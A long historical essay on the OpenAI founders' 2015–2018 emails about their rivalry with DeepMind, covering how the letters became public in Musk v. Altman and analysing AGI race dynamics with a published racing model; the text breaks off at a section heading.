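# The rivalry with Google DeepMind in the OpenAI founders' emails, 2015–2018

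## The correspondents, their rival, and how the letters became public

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Between May 2015 and December 2018, four of its founders, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, often wrote to one another about a competitor, DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns. They feared that DeepMind would be the first to build artificial general intelligence, giving one company or one man far too much power. Almost nobody outside their circle had read the letters before March 2024, when OpenAI published a handful in response to a lawsuit from Musk.

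Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work. A program that plays Go better than any human does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. OpenAI (2025), in counterclaims against Musk, defined AGI slightly more strictly, as AI "with the ability to outperform humans". The founders' terminology was loose. In the letters collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman writes of "the first general AI" in June 2015, Musk of "digital intelligence" that December, and Sutskever of "full human level AI" two months later. By the summer of 2017 Sutskever was writing "AGI". So when two of them estimated DeepMind's odds of reaching AGI, they may have meant slightly different things by it.

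### The people

Musk already ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX when he and Altman became OpenAI's first co-chairs. He was also its most important early donor. He pledged $1 billion, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that he gave about $38 million. He left the board in February 2018.

Altman headed Y Combinator, an investment firm that backs very young companies, and he first planned the laboratory as a branch of it called "YC AI". He wrote the earliest letter in the series. Brockman, later OpenAI's president, handled much of the practical work of the first years, including the job offers. He also took notes on calls and kept a diary that later proved important in court. Sutskever was the scientist among the four and the only one who had worked at Google, where he worked on machine translation before joining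 OpenAI. He had also helped create AlexNet, an image-recognition network that drew many researchers to neural networks. He made most of the technical judgements in the correspondence.

Three other people wrote or carried letters. One was Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who passed messages between Musk and the rest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), described her as a "conduit between Musk and OpenAI". She testified that her job was to keep Musk and the other three aligned, according to California Insider's *Musk companion, former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis testifies in OpenAI trial*. She joined OpenAI's board in 2020, well after Musk had left it. She and Musk later had children together, and the judge thought their relationship "highly relevant" to how far a jury should believe her.

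Zilis's ties to both sides also affect how to read the documents. Some of the evidence of what Musk wanted in 2017 comes from Zilis telling Brockman how Musk had sounded, and some of the evidence of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted comes from her summary of a meeting for Musk. These accounts are secondhand, but they are still valuable because she wrote them within hours or days of the conversations.

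Andrej Karpathy, a computer-vision researcher, was a member of OpenAI's founding team. In June 2017 Musk hired him away to lead Tesla's vision work, and joked in an email that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, by Hayden Field of The Verge, lists that email among the trial exhibits. Karpathy was therefore working for Tesla when he wrote his main contribution to the correspondence, a January 2018 letter on how OpenAI might pay for its research.

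Sam Teller was Musk's chief of staff. In the emails, he is mostly copied or forwarding press questions to Musk. Field gives Zilis the same title in another entry, though her job was rather different from his.

### DeepMind, Google Brain and "Google"

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with the stated aim of building general AI. Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind stayed in London under Hassabis, its chief executive, and kept its own research programme.

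Google had a second major AI group at the time, Google Brain, based in California. DeepMind and Google Brain shared an owner and some hardware but had separate leaders and staff until Google merged them as Google DeepMind in 2023. Press accounts often use the merged name for events of 2016 or 2018.

The founders knew that Google Brain and DeepMind were separate groups. In a July 2017 letter, Sutskever estimated the chips available to each and described DeepMind as renting some of its machines from Brain. In January 2018, Karpathy listed Brain as something Google had "in addition to DeepMind". But in their shorter and angrier messages, the founders tended to call their opponent "Google", "DeepMind/Google" or just "Demis". The choice of name matters because a fear about Google was mostly about money and computers, while a fear about Demis Hassabis was about his character and intentions. Fears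 about Hassabis are common enough in the documents that PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* called him an "absolutely huge" theme of the whole case.

### Five releases

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and filed a new suit in federal court on 5 August that year (dates from Wikipedia's *Musk v. Altman*). His complaint was, roughly, that OpenAI had abandoned the nonprofit purpose for which he had given it money. Each stage of the dispute made more of the correspondence public.

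On 5 March 2024 OpenAI (2024) answered the first suit with a post titled *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. Three of the four correspondents, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, signed the post and attached four of their email chains. The chains date from November 2015, January 2016, the end of January and start of February 2018, and December 2018. A GitHub user, sdan (2024), saved a copy of them the day after the post appeared. Readers could see that the founders had been thinking about Google at the beginning and end of this period, but the post included no emails from the two years in between.

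The second batch came in November 2024, as exhibits in the federal case. It supplied the beginning of the story: Altman's first proposal to Musk in May 2015, the scramble to hold on to recruits in December 2015, and an exchange about pay in February 2016 in which Musk described the strain that DeepMind was causing him. It also contained the long letter of September 2017 in which Brockman and Sutskever objected to the control Musk was asking for. Internal Tech Emails, in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, reprinted the first and last of these with their headers. (Internal Tech Emails is a newsletter that republishes business correspondence from court files.)

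OpenAI replied on 13 December 2024 with a second, much longer post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI (2024) arranged letters along a timeline and added much of what the March selection had left out, especially the technical letters of June and July 2017 on how much computing power AGI might take. It also included screenshots of chats between Brockman and Zilis, which show that summer's negotiations almost hour by hour.

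Thousands of pages of evidence were unsealed in January 2026, including parts of sworn interviews with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, as Heath (2026) reported in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. Musk's lawyers had quoted from Brockman's diary in a court filing, and on 16 January OpenAI published longer passages from it, along with notes of a September 2017 call, in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Unlike the founders' letters to one another, the diary includes some of what Brockman was not willing to tell Musk.

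The last and largest release came with the trial, held in Oakland in April and May 2026. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), issued in March, required the lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by three o'clock each day. Much of the material released this way was Musk's own correspondence: an email to colleagues at his company Neuralink in December 2016 about DeepMind's speed, another to the head of the games company Valve in November 2018, and private texts with Zilis about Hassabis. The trial ended on 18 May, when the jury found that Musk had sued too late, a verdict the judge adopted (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

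The two sides at the trial often marked the same document as an exhibit, so one document can have two exhibit numbers. Altman's five-point plan of June 2015 is both Exhibit 5 and Exhibit 502, and an exchange of July 2017 about China is both Exhibit 93 and Exhibit 631.

### What the redactions hid

On 2 January 2016 Musk received a letter that congratulated him on a rocket landing and then argued that OpenAI's enthusiasm for open-sourcing AI was dangerous. OpenAI hid the sender's name when it released the letter in March 2024, so readers could tell only that somebody well informed had objected and that Musk thought the objection worth forwarding to his partners. The court's copy, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), shows that the sender was Demis Hassabis. A letter that had looked like advice from a concerned acquaintance was therefore the head of the rival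 laboratory telling OpenAI, three weeks after its launch, that its founding idea might make the world less safe.

The same name, "Demis", is missing from Musk's letter of 26 December 2018 in both of OpenAI's 2024 posts, but appears in the trial exhibit. In the posts, the words "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of" are followed by a blank, and readers could reasonably have guessed that the missing word was "Google".

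The redactions follow no obvious rule. OpenAI's December 2024 post covers Hassabis's first name in the December 2018 letter but leaves it legible in the September 2017 letter. Some redactions are ordinary courtesy, such as those covering email addresses or, in the Hassabis letter, a new year's greeting to Musk's family. Others remove evidence. sdan's copy of the March 2024 emails has no name on the letter proposing that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Karpathy wrote it, and anyone who knew that would also have known that he worked for Tesla. The December post also blacks out whole paragraphs of the 2016 and 2017 letters, including a passage at the end of Sutskever's long letter on hardware.

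### Gaps, dates and names

Each of these releases was selective. OpenAI chose what went into its posts, and Musk's lawyers chose what to quote in their filings. The trial exhibits include only documents that one side wanted the jury to see and the judge allowed. For example, OpenAI left the September 2017 letter out of its March 2024 post, although the letter contains the company's best evidence that Musk wanted too much control. In the same letter, Brockman and Sutskever also ask Altman whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation", which may or may not be why OpenAI omitted it. OpenAI printed the letter in full that December, when it was already public.

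The published letters were selected, but where one survives in both an OpenAI post and the court file, the wording matches closely, apart from blanks and small typing differences. The larger worry is what the correspondents didn't write down. Musk's entire answer to Altman's first proposal was that it was "probably worth a conversation", and at several turning points in 2017 and 2018 he replied by suggesting a call or a meeting. In December 2018 Altman told him, referring to fundraising and hardware plans, that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". Both subjects were central to the rivalry. When Zilis urged Musk by text in February 2018 to find some way of slowing Hassabis down, Musk doubted that he could, and they agreed to speak by phone that evening. Brockman's notes record a few such conversations, as he heard them.

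Testimony given eight years later does not fill the gaps in the record very well. At the trial, Zilis recalled messages that she had not recalled in her earlier sworn interview. Lopatto (2026), reporting from the courtroom, noted her explanation that she had since reviewed the documents many times. Testimony from a witness who has reread the documents that often adds little to them.

The releases contain almost nothing from DeepMind itself. Hassabis's letter of January 2016 is his one substantial message, and everything else about his laboratory is what its competitors believed or had heard. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had reported to Hassabis, called most of it "absolute rubbish" when the November 2024 letters appeared, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). Like the founders, he was not a disinterested witness. Even so,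 the letters are much better evidence of the founders' fears than of DeepMind's actions.

The headers and signatures of the letters are the best source for dates and authorship, with the court's copy preferred where two versions differ. Some apparent discrepancies are only differences in time zone. In the exchange of 2 January 2016, Sutskever's reply is stamped 9:06 in the 2024 copy and 11:06 in the 2026 copy, and Musk appears to forward Hassabis's letter two hours before Hassabis wrote it. In Pacific time, Hassabis's letter is from 8:12 (stamped 10:12 US Central), Musk forwarded it at 8:18, Sutskever answered at 9:06 (11:06 Central), and Musk replied at 9:11 (stamped 17:11 universal time), so the exchange took about an hour.

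OpenAI's post gives three replies to Brockman and Sutskever's letter, two from Musk and one from Altman, the same time of 2:17 p.m. on 20 September 2017. In the court text that Internal Tech Emails reprinted, only Musk's first reply has that time. His second comes about an hour later, and Altman's arrives at 9:17 the next morning. The repeated time in OpenAI's post looks like a copying error. It matters a little because OpenAI's version has Altman declaring his enthusiasm for the nonprofit in the same minute that Musk breaks off talks, while in the court's version he has had a night to think about it.

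Journalists working quickly through thousands of pages also made mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* attributes to Musk the line that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", but Brockman and Sutskever wrote it in September 2017, telling Musk what they understood his worry to be. Bloomberg Government called Zilis a "fellow board member" in connection with an email from the same month, years before she joined the board. The Verge's later list of exhibits, *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026), quotes Hassabis as doubting that open-sourcing would "magically solve the AI problem". The exhibit has "the safety problem", and the difference matters because Hassabis's argument was specifically about safety.

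Forwarded and joint letters cause the rest of the confusion. Karpathy wrote the Tesla proposal of January 2018, which Musk forwarded with the comment that it was "exactly right". The letter of 20 September 2017 is signed "Greg & Ilya", but it was sent from Sutskever's email address, and many accounts credit it to him alone.

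## 2015: founding a laboratory so that Google would not be first

On the evening of 25 May 2015 Altman sent Musk an email with the subject line "question". He had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and believed the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which Internal Tech Emails reprinted from the court file, is only six sentences long, but most of the founders' case for OpenAI is already in it:

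1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI.
2. So somebody will develop it, and somebody will be first.
3. It matters who is first, and Google would be a bad choice.
4. So someone else should try to get there before Google.

Altman gave no reason for the third step. Immediately after the fourth, he proposed that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could attract many of the top fifty or so researchers. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and if the project worked, the researchers would be paid like startup employees.

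### From "YC AI" to "Freemind"

A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk the numbered plan reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The laboratory would begin with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. It would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't clear how to do that, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers would receive Y Combinator shares, so that their rewards would not depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

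That summer some of the future founders met for dinner at the Rosewood Hotel in Menlo Park. Musk and Sutskever were there, according to an April 2016 Wired article copied at cur.at. Brockman, who was leaving the payments company Stripe, testified about a Menlo Park dinner that was probably the same one. According to Lopatto and Lawler's (2026) courtroom notes for The Verge, Brockman said that Musk arrived an hour late, that the talk was about AGI, and that he himself got a ride home with Altman.

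By October, Altman and Musk were discussing money and control in their emails. Altman wanted a "Safety Board" that would act as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to Field's list of exhibits. He and Musk would be its first two members, and up to three others might join over the following year. Gates had not yet committed any money, though Altman hoped to "have him locked down next week". Altman thought Mark Zuckerberg would probably decline because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. Musk answered that governance was "critical", because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

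Altman's draft of 20 November changed the arrangement again, making "YC AI" a nonprofit registered in Delaware. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board, with two outsiders to be elected later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected that this sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, and that paying researchers partly in Y Combinator shares would muddle their incentives. He suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders). OpenAI later emphasized this sentence because Musk was suing over the loss of the nonprofit.

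He changed his mind within days. In another November email, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity that would put any surplus into its reserves. The email is probably from the 22nd, because he and Brockman both mention a recent call. He offered sensor data from Tesla's cars and as much of his own time as would be useful, even if that somewhat harmed his companies. If AI was perhaps the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief".

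In the same email he suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind", to convey that its digital intelligence would be freely available to everyone, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In Tolkien, the ring gives its owner power over everyone else. Musk's comparison gave Altman's third step the reason it had lacked six months earlier, which was that DeepMind meant to keep the most powerful technology in the world for itself. He offered no evidence that this was DeepMind's plan.

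Brockman and Altman proposed the less pointed names Axon, AI Summer and Difference Engine, in an exchange reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). Musk thought Axon sounded too much like Exxon, and was also considering "Freeman", after the hero of the video game Half-Life. On 24 November he was willing to support "Cogito", and on 3 December he suggested "the Open AI Institute". That name kept the contrast with DeepMind, but only a reader who knew the history would notice it.

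### The billion dollars

On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. He hoped OpenAI could enter the field "as a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk liked the draft but wanted more in it for the general public. He also wrote that they needed to announce a much bigger figure than the planned $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed a commitment of $1 billion and added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

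Musk based the $1 billion figure on what rivals were spending, and nobody in these emails worked out what the research would cost. OpenAI announced the $1 billion as the combined commitment of all its funders, but said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

Most of the money never came. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The total, about $135 million, was much closer to the original plan than to Musk's number. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk confirmed under cross-examination that he gave $38 million, but said he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that he had begun to lose trust in the team around 2017. Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published, record Musk complaining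 that he had supplied 70% of the cash so far, while people named on the website had given nothing. Both sides' figures can be right if most of the other donations came later.

The pledge's first purpose was to recruit people. When Musk and Altman rewrote the opening paragraphs on 8 December, Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release" was to attract top talent, and that he wasn't sure Brockman understood this. They admitted in their text that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. In their drafts, Musk warned against digital intelligence becoming "overly concentrated" and Altman against its being "in the hands of the few", but neither named Google. Fortune (2015), writing in the week of the launch, described a group that wanted to "put their thumbs on the scale in favor of humans", suggesting to readers that the opponent was the machines.

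### The contest for Sutskever

Sutskever was the most important recruit. The November plan gave him one of three board seats before he had agreed to join. He was then at Google Brain (Local News Matters mistakenly places him at DeepMind), so the founders were competing for him with Google's leaders in California, not with Hassabis. Google offered him $6 million, according to his testimony as reported in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026). In his standard letter, Brockman was offering recruits a salary of $175,000.

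Two of the founders have since claimed credit for hiring Sutskever. Musk testified that he recruited Sutskever while Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, repeatedly tried to make him stay. After Sutskever joined OpenAI, Musk said, Page "refused to speak to me ever again", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). Brockman told the court that Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then waver, that they discussed it several times, and that Sutskever finally agreed by text message just before the launch, Local News Matters reports.

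The emails from the time fit Brockman's account of the timing. On the morning of the launch, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes". Altman replied at 12:15, 75 minutes before the news was due out, that Sutskever had "just" given his word. But a late yes to Brockman does not rule out that Musk's name, money or persuasion had already largely convinced Sutskever.

Musk's backing made it possible to compete with Google, but he was also one of Sutskever's reasons for hesitating to join. In texts to Brockman that Lopatto and Lawler quote, Sutskever imagined Musk spending half a day a week with them and worried that the place "can become very stressful". He added that "since he'll be bankrolling it, itll be hard to stop it".

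### 11 December 2015

At 11:30 on the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day, "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering" recruits at NIPS, the main annual conference on machine learning, and seemed to be planning "to go to war over this". He asked whether Musk minded immediately raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk first asked about Sutskever and offered to call anyone who was uncertain. An hour later Altman reported that the team felt great and that someone had said DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

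That afternoon Musk wrote to the eight founding staff members. He told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well", but that they had right on their side, and added, "I like the odds." Most of the message was about hiring. He wrote that a company's output was "the vector sum of the people within it", so OpenAI would prevail if it attracted the most talented people and pointed them in the same direction. He advised looking for brilliant students who had not yet finished their degrees, since it was better to hire them before they made a breakthrough.

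OpenAI gave the team their raise the day after the launch. Brockman wrote in a February 2016 email, collected in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that everyone's salary had gone from $175,000 to $275,000. In return, he had asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

Altman was passing on a rumour about DeepMind's counteroffers, and the emails do not show that the offers arrived. The rumour alone was enough for OpenAI to raise its starting salary by more than half in a single day. The only DeepMind figure Brockman gave in February was $250,000 a year for the researcher John Schulman, who thought he could easily have got $300,000. That may have been an ordinary job offer from before the launch. If it was one of the counteroffers, it was hardly massive, since OpenAI was by then paying about the same.

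### What the witnesses said about motive

Musk and Brockman both gave evidence in 2026 about why OpenAI began. They were opposing parties in a lawsuit with a great deal of money at stake, and they were recalling conversations from more than ten years earlier.

Musk traced OpenAI's founding to an argument with Larry Page. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived. When Musk called this insane, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly prefers his own species to digital minds. Dawn quotes Musk as telling the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'." In *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Musk dated the conversation to 2015 and recalled Page predicting that AI would bring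 a utopia.

The press had reported the argument before Musk first sued, so he did not make up the story for the trial. The New York Times (2024) described party guests looking on and Musk calling the insult "the last straw". Mollman (2023), in Fortune, named the fight over Sutskever as a big reason the friendship ended. But the quarrel explains at most why Musk joined. Altman made the first proposal, and his emails to Musk about the plan do not mention Page.

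Musk's emails show that he changed his mind about the form of the organisation. On 20 November 2015 he preferred a company with a nonprofit beside it, and by about the 22nd he preferred a charity. His statement that the opposite of Google would be "an open-source non-profit" makes the choice sound like a more direct result of the quarrel than the emails suggest.

Brockman testified that the first thing he recalled Musk asking at a dinner with him and Altman was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Musk then raised the subject "many, many times" over the next few years and was "very consistent and fixated", according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of a Verge article. This testimony helped Brockman's side, which wanted the jury to think that Musk cared more about beating a rival than about the nonprofit, but Musk's own emails support his account.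 In 2016, Musk described a dinner he had with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding as "extremely alarming".

### Testing the premises

Altman was probably right that nobody could stop AI. Rich companies were already paying for the research, and any one of them could carry on if another gave up. But slowing it down would have been easier. If about fifty people mattered most, as Altman's own email suggested, an agreement among them or a rule binding their few employers might have delayed it. Altman promised to support regulation, but by June he wanted to hold back a letter calling for it until the laboratory was running, partly because he expected more people to sign by then.

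The premise can also make itself true, because a company that enters the race on the grounds that the others won't stop gives them another reason to continue. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for Musk that "each company feels that it needs to be in this race", according to Local News Matters. In cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI.

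The second premise, that somebody will be first, is trivial unless being first brings lasting power. The founders were in two minds about this. They wrote as if the winner could rule everyone else, and yet their remedy was to spread the technology as widely as possible, so that no one user could dominate. If spreading it works, it matters less whether Google finishes a few months ahead. If the first laboratory to finish can dominate, then OpenAI had to win outright, and publishing its methods would help competitors with more computers. (Hassabis attacked the openness on other grounds a few weeks after the launch.)

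The evidence in 2015 that Google would be the wrong winner was one remark attributed to Page, Musk's low opinion of Hassabis, and the general point that a large company answers to its shareholders. The last is the strongest, but Altman still needed to show that his alternative would be better. In June that alternative was a committee of five very rich men, and in October it was a Safety Board that would begin with himself and Musk. They may well have had better intentions than Google, but nobody outside the group could have overruled them, and Musk had much the same objection to DeepMind.

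Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project is also awkward. The Americans started that project because they feared a German bomb, and they finished their own even though the Germans turned out to be far behind.

### Does another competitor make the race safer?

Even if all three premises are true, starting a new laboratory wouldn't necessarily help, because it also changes how the others behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already presented a small mathematical model of this problem.

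In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Lowering its safety therefore makes a team more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely if it does. The larger μ is, the more capability decides the race and the less a team gains by lowering its safety.

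The last parameter is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

When each of *n* teams knows its own capability but not the others', a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 0.5, a team with capability 1 chooses a safety level of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, against one rival and 1/2, or 0.5, against two.

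The newcomer has another effect as well. In this version only the weaker teams cut corners, and with more teams in the race it is less likely that a weak one will win. Which effect is bigger depends on μ. The table gives the probability of disaster at *e* = 0.5, worked out from the formulas in the paper:

| What the teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, three teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, three teams |
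|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 63% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

A third team lowers the danger only in the middle row, and only when μ, the importance of skill, is above 2.67. Musk's remark about the vector sum of people suggests that he thought of AI as a contest of skill, which would mean a high μ, where a third team can lower the danger. But if enmity, *e*, rises from 0.5 to 1, a third team raises the danger even at μ = 4, from 8.3% to 10.5%. Enmity was probably not low, since the founders asked whether the rival's chief was evil.

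Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the top row, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. In the top row, a new team never helps. To reduce the number of teams, they suggested encouraging groups to merge.

The founders' best reply, I think many readers would agree, is that the model measures the wrong thing.

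In the model, only accidents are bad outcomes, so any AI that works is a good outcome, whoever owns it. Altman's email, however, was about who would own the AI. Adding ownership to the model takes one assumption that is not in the paper: a working AI is worth 1 to the world if OpenAI builds it, and some smaller amount *v* if one of two existing companies does.

In the unfavourable case in the middle row, where μ = 1, the race ends well 44% of the time without OpenAI, giving an expected value of 0.44*v*. With OpenAI it ends well only 37.5% of the time, but OpenAI is the winner in a third of those good outcomes, so the expected value is 0.125 + 0.25*v*. The second figure is larger when *v* is below about 0.64, so founding OpenAI was worth the extra danger if a success by Google was less than about two-thirds as good as a success by OpenAI.

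That calculation gives OpenAI the same chance of winning as its rivals, but Musk had just told the staff that they were outgunned by a ridiculous margin. If OpenAI's share of the good outcomes is one in ten and the danger stays the same, *v* has to be below about 0.35. Someone who believed Musk's account of Larry Page could easily put it that low, but someone who expected Google to become an unusually profitable monopoly probably would not.

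## 2016: Hassabis's objection, the contest for researchers, and the first odds

In the weeks after OpenAI's launch, its founders told interviewers that AI would be safer if everybody had it. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk to disagree. He said he presumed Musk realised that open-sourcing AI (publishing the code and methods for anyone to use) was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He wrote that there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to a blog post for some of the "more obvious points", mentioned "other important considerations" without naming any, and asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments.

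In the thread, as Internal Tech Emails reprinted it from the court's copy, Sutskever told Musk privately that Hassabis had a point, but there is no reply to Hassabis.

### The essay Hassabis recommended

The post, "Should AI Be Open?", appeared on the blog Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. Its author, a psychiatrist who writes under the name Scott Alexander, imagined a race between Dr Good, who wants an AI that respects human values, and Dr Amoral, who doesn't care and works faster because he skips the years of testing. Dr Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a lead big enough to spend some of it on safety. If everyone publishes everything, Dr Good has no lead, and the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI develops.

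How much this matters depends on what happens once AI reaches roughly human level. If it then improves slowly, people have years to notice and correct mistakes, and openness has a large benefit because nobody can use sole possession of the best AI to dominate everyone else. In a hard takeoff, a very rapid jump from that level to far beyond human ability, there may be no time for corrections, and everyone else's weaker systems can't restrain the one that has jumped ahead. Alexander thought a hard takeoff was likely enough that OpenAI was making a bad bet. One of his reasons was that evolution took millions of years to produce hominids with spears, who then took only tens of thousands more to produce nuclear weapons.

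The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues can be used to quantify his argument. Its parameter μ measures how far apart the teams' capabilities can be, and publishing everything would lower μ because everyone would work from the same code. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5, and each team knowing only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 56% when μ is 1. Halving μ raises that chance to 78%. The model leaves out one benefit of openness: a laboratory can publish what it learns about safety, and even Dr Amoral might then use it if it put him at no disadvantage.

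But Alexander's argument favours secrecy only if the leading developer is Dr Good. At the start of 2016, DeepMind was probably in the lead. Hassabis could read the essay and see his laboratory as the careful one, which needed to stay ahead so that it could be careful. Musk had compared DeepMind to the ring that rules all the others. The two men could have agreed on every step of the argument about takeoffs and still taken opposite positions on secrecy, because they disagreed about which of them was Dr Good.

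Hassabis had conflicting interests. Researchers like to publish, so a promise of openness helped OpenAI compete with him for staff. But Google could use anything OpenAI published and had many more computers to run it on, so he was also asking OpenAI to stop giving Google free research. Two years later, Karpathy warned Musk that Google could benefit from OpenAI's openness in this way.

### "Less open"

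Sutskever summarised the essay for Musk within the hour. If a hard takeoff occurs, he wrote, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe one. He didn't dispute either condition. "As we get closer to building AI", he wrote, it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

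Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Less than four weeks earlier, Musk's draft of the launch announcement had said the company's philosophy was to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible". Sutskever was now proposing that OpenAI share the benefits but keep the technology. The founders' answer to Google had been that no single owner could dominate if thousands of people had the technology. Under Sutskever's proposal, everyone else would depend on OpenAI's goodwill. That may still be the better plan in a hard takeoff, but it gives up the protection that made OpenAI different from a well-meaning DeepMind.

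A laboratory also has to know how close it is if it plans to become less open "as we get closer", and it can't take back what it has already published. In Sutskever's favour, methods usually go out of date within a few years, so early papers might not help anyone much by the time AI nears human level. People might well notice AI approaching that level, which is about where a hard takeoff begins.

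In March, Wired's fact-checker asked whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman sent Musk a draft answer on the 21st. It said that this seemed the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology", and that OpenAI would in any case give away all the benefits. So the reservation wasn't a secret, but Brockman left out recruitment and said only that being less open might be better, where Sutskever had written that it would make sense.

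The fact-checker also asked whether OpenAI believed that spreading the most sophisticated AI as widely as possible was humanity's best protection against malicious AI. Brockman answered that many agents of roughly equal ability could "keep any one bad actor in check", and that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Alexander had attacked this claim on the grounds that capabilities would not stay roughly equal in a hard takeoff. Musk's whole response to both drafts was "Sounds good".

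In April, after Mark Zuckerberg called his fears about AI "hysterical" and a New York Times reporter asked for a reaction, he gave the press a simpler version. He wrote to Teller that AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person" and added, "That is why we created OpenAI", in an email reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

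According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Brockman told Musk in May 2016 that "Google's policy people" wanted to speak to him. They seem to have feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that it was "wrong to have any closed-source AI". Brockman planned to reassure them. He told Musk that he had no problem with companies keeping things proprietary, and that OpenAI "may even generate revenue ourselves one day". Musk asked who at Google had called.

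Google had little reason to worry, because OpenAI's research director had already recommended keeping the science private when the time came. Google's staff presumably didn't know about the recommendation, and neither did Hassabis, whose letter had prompted it, unless Musk told him.

### A chance of more than 10%

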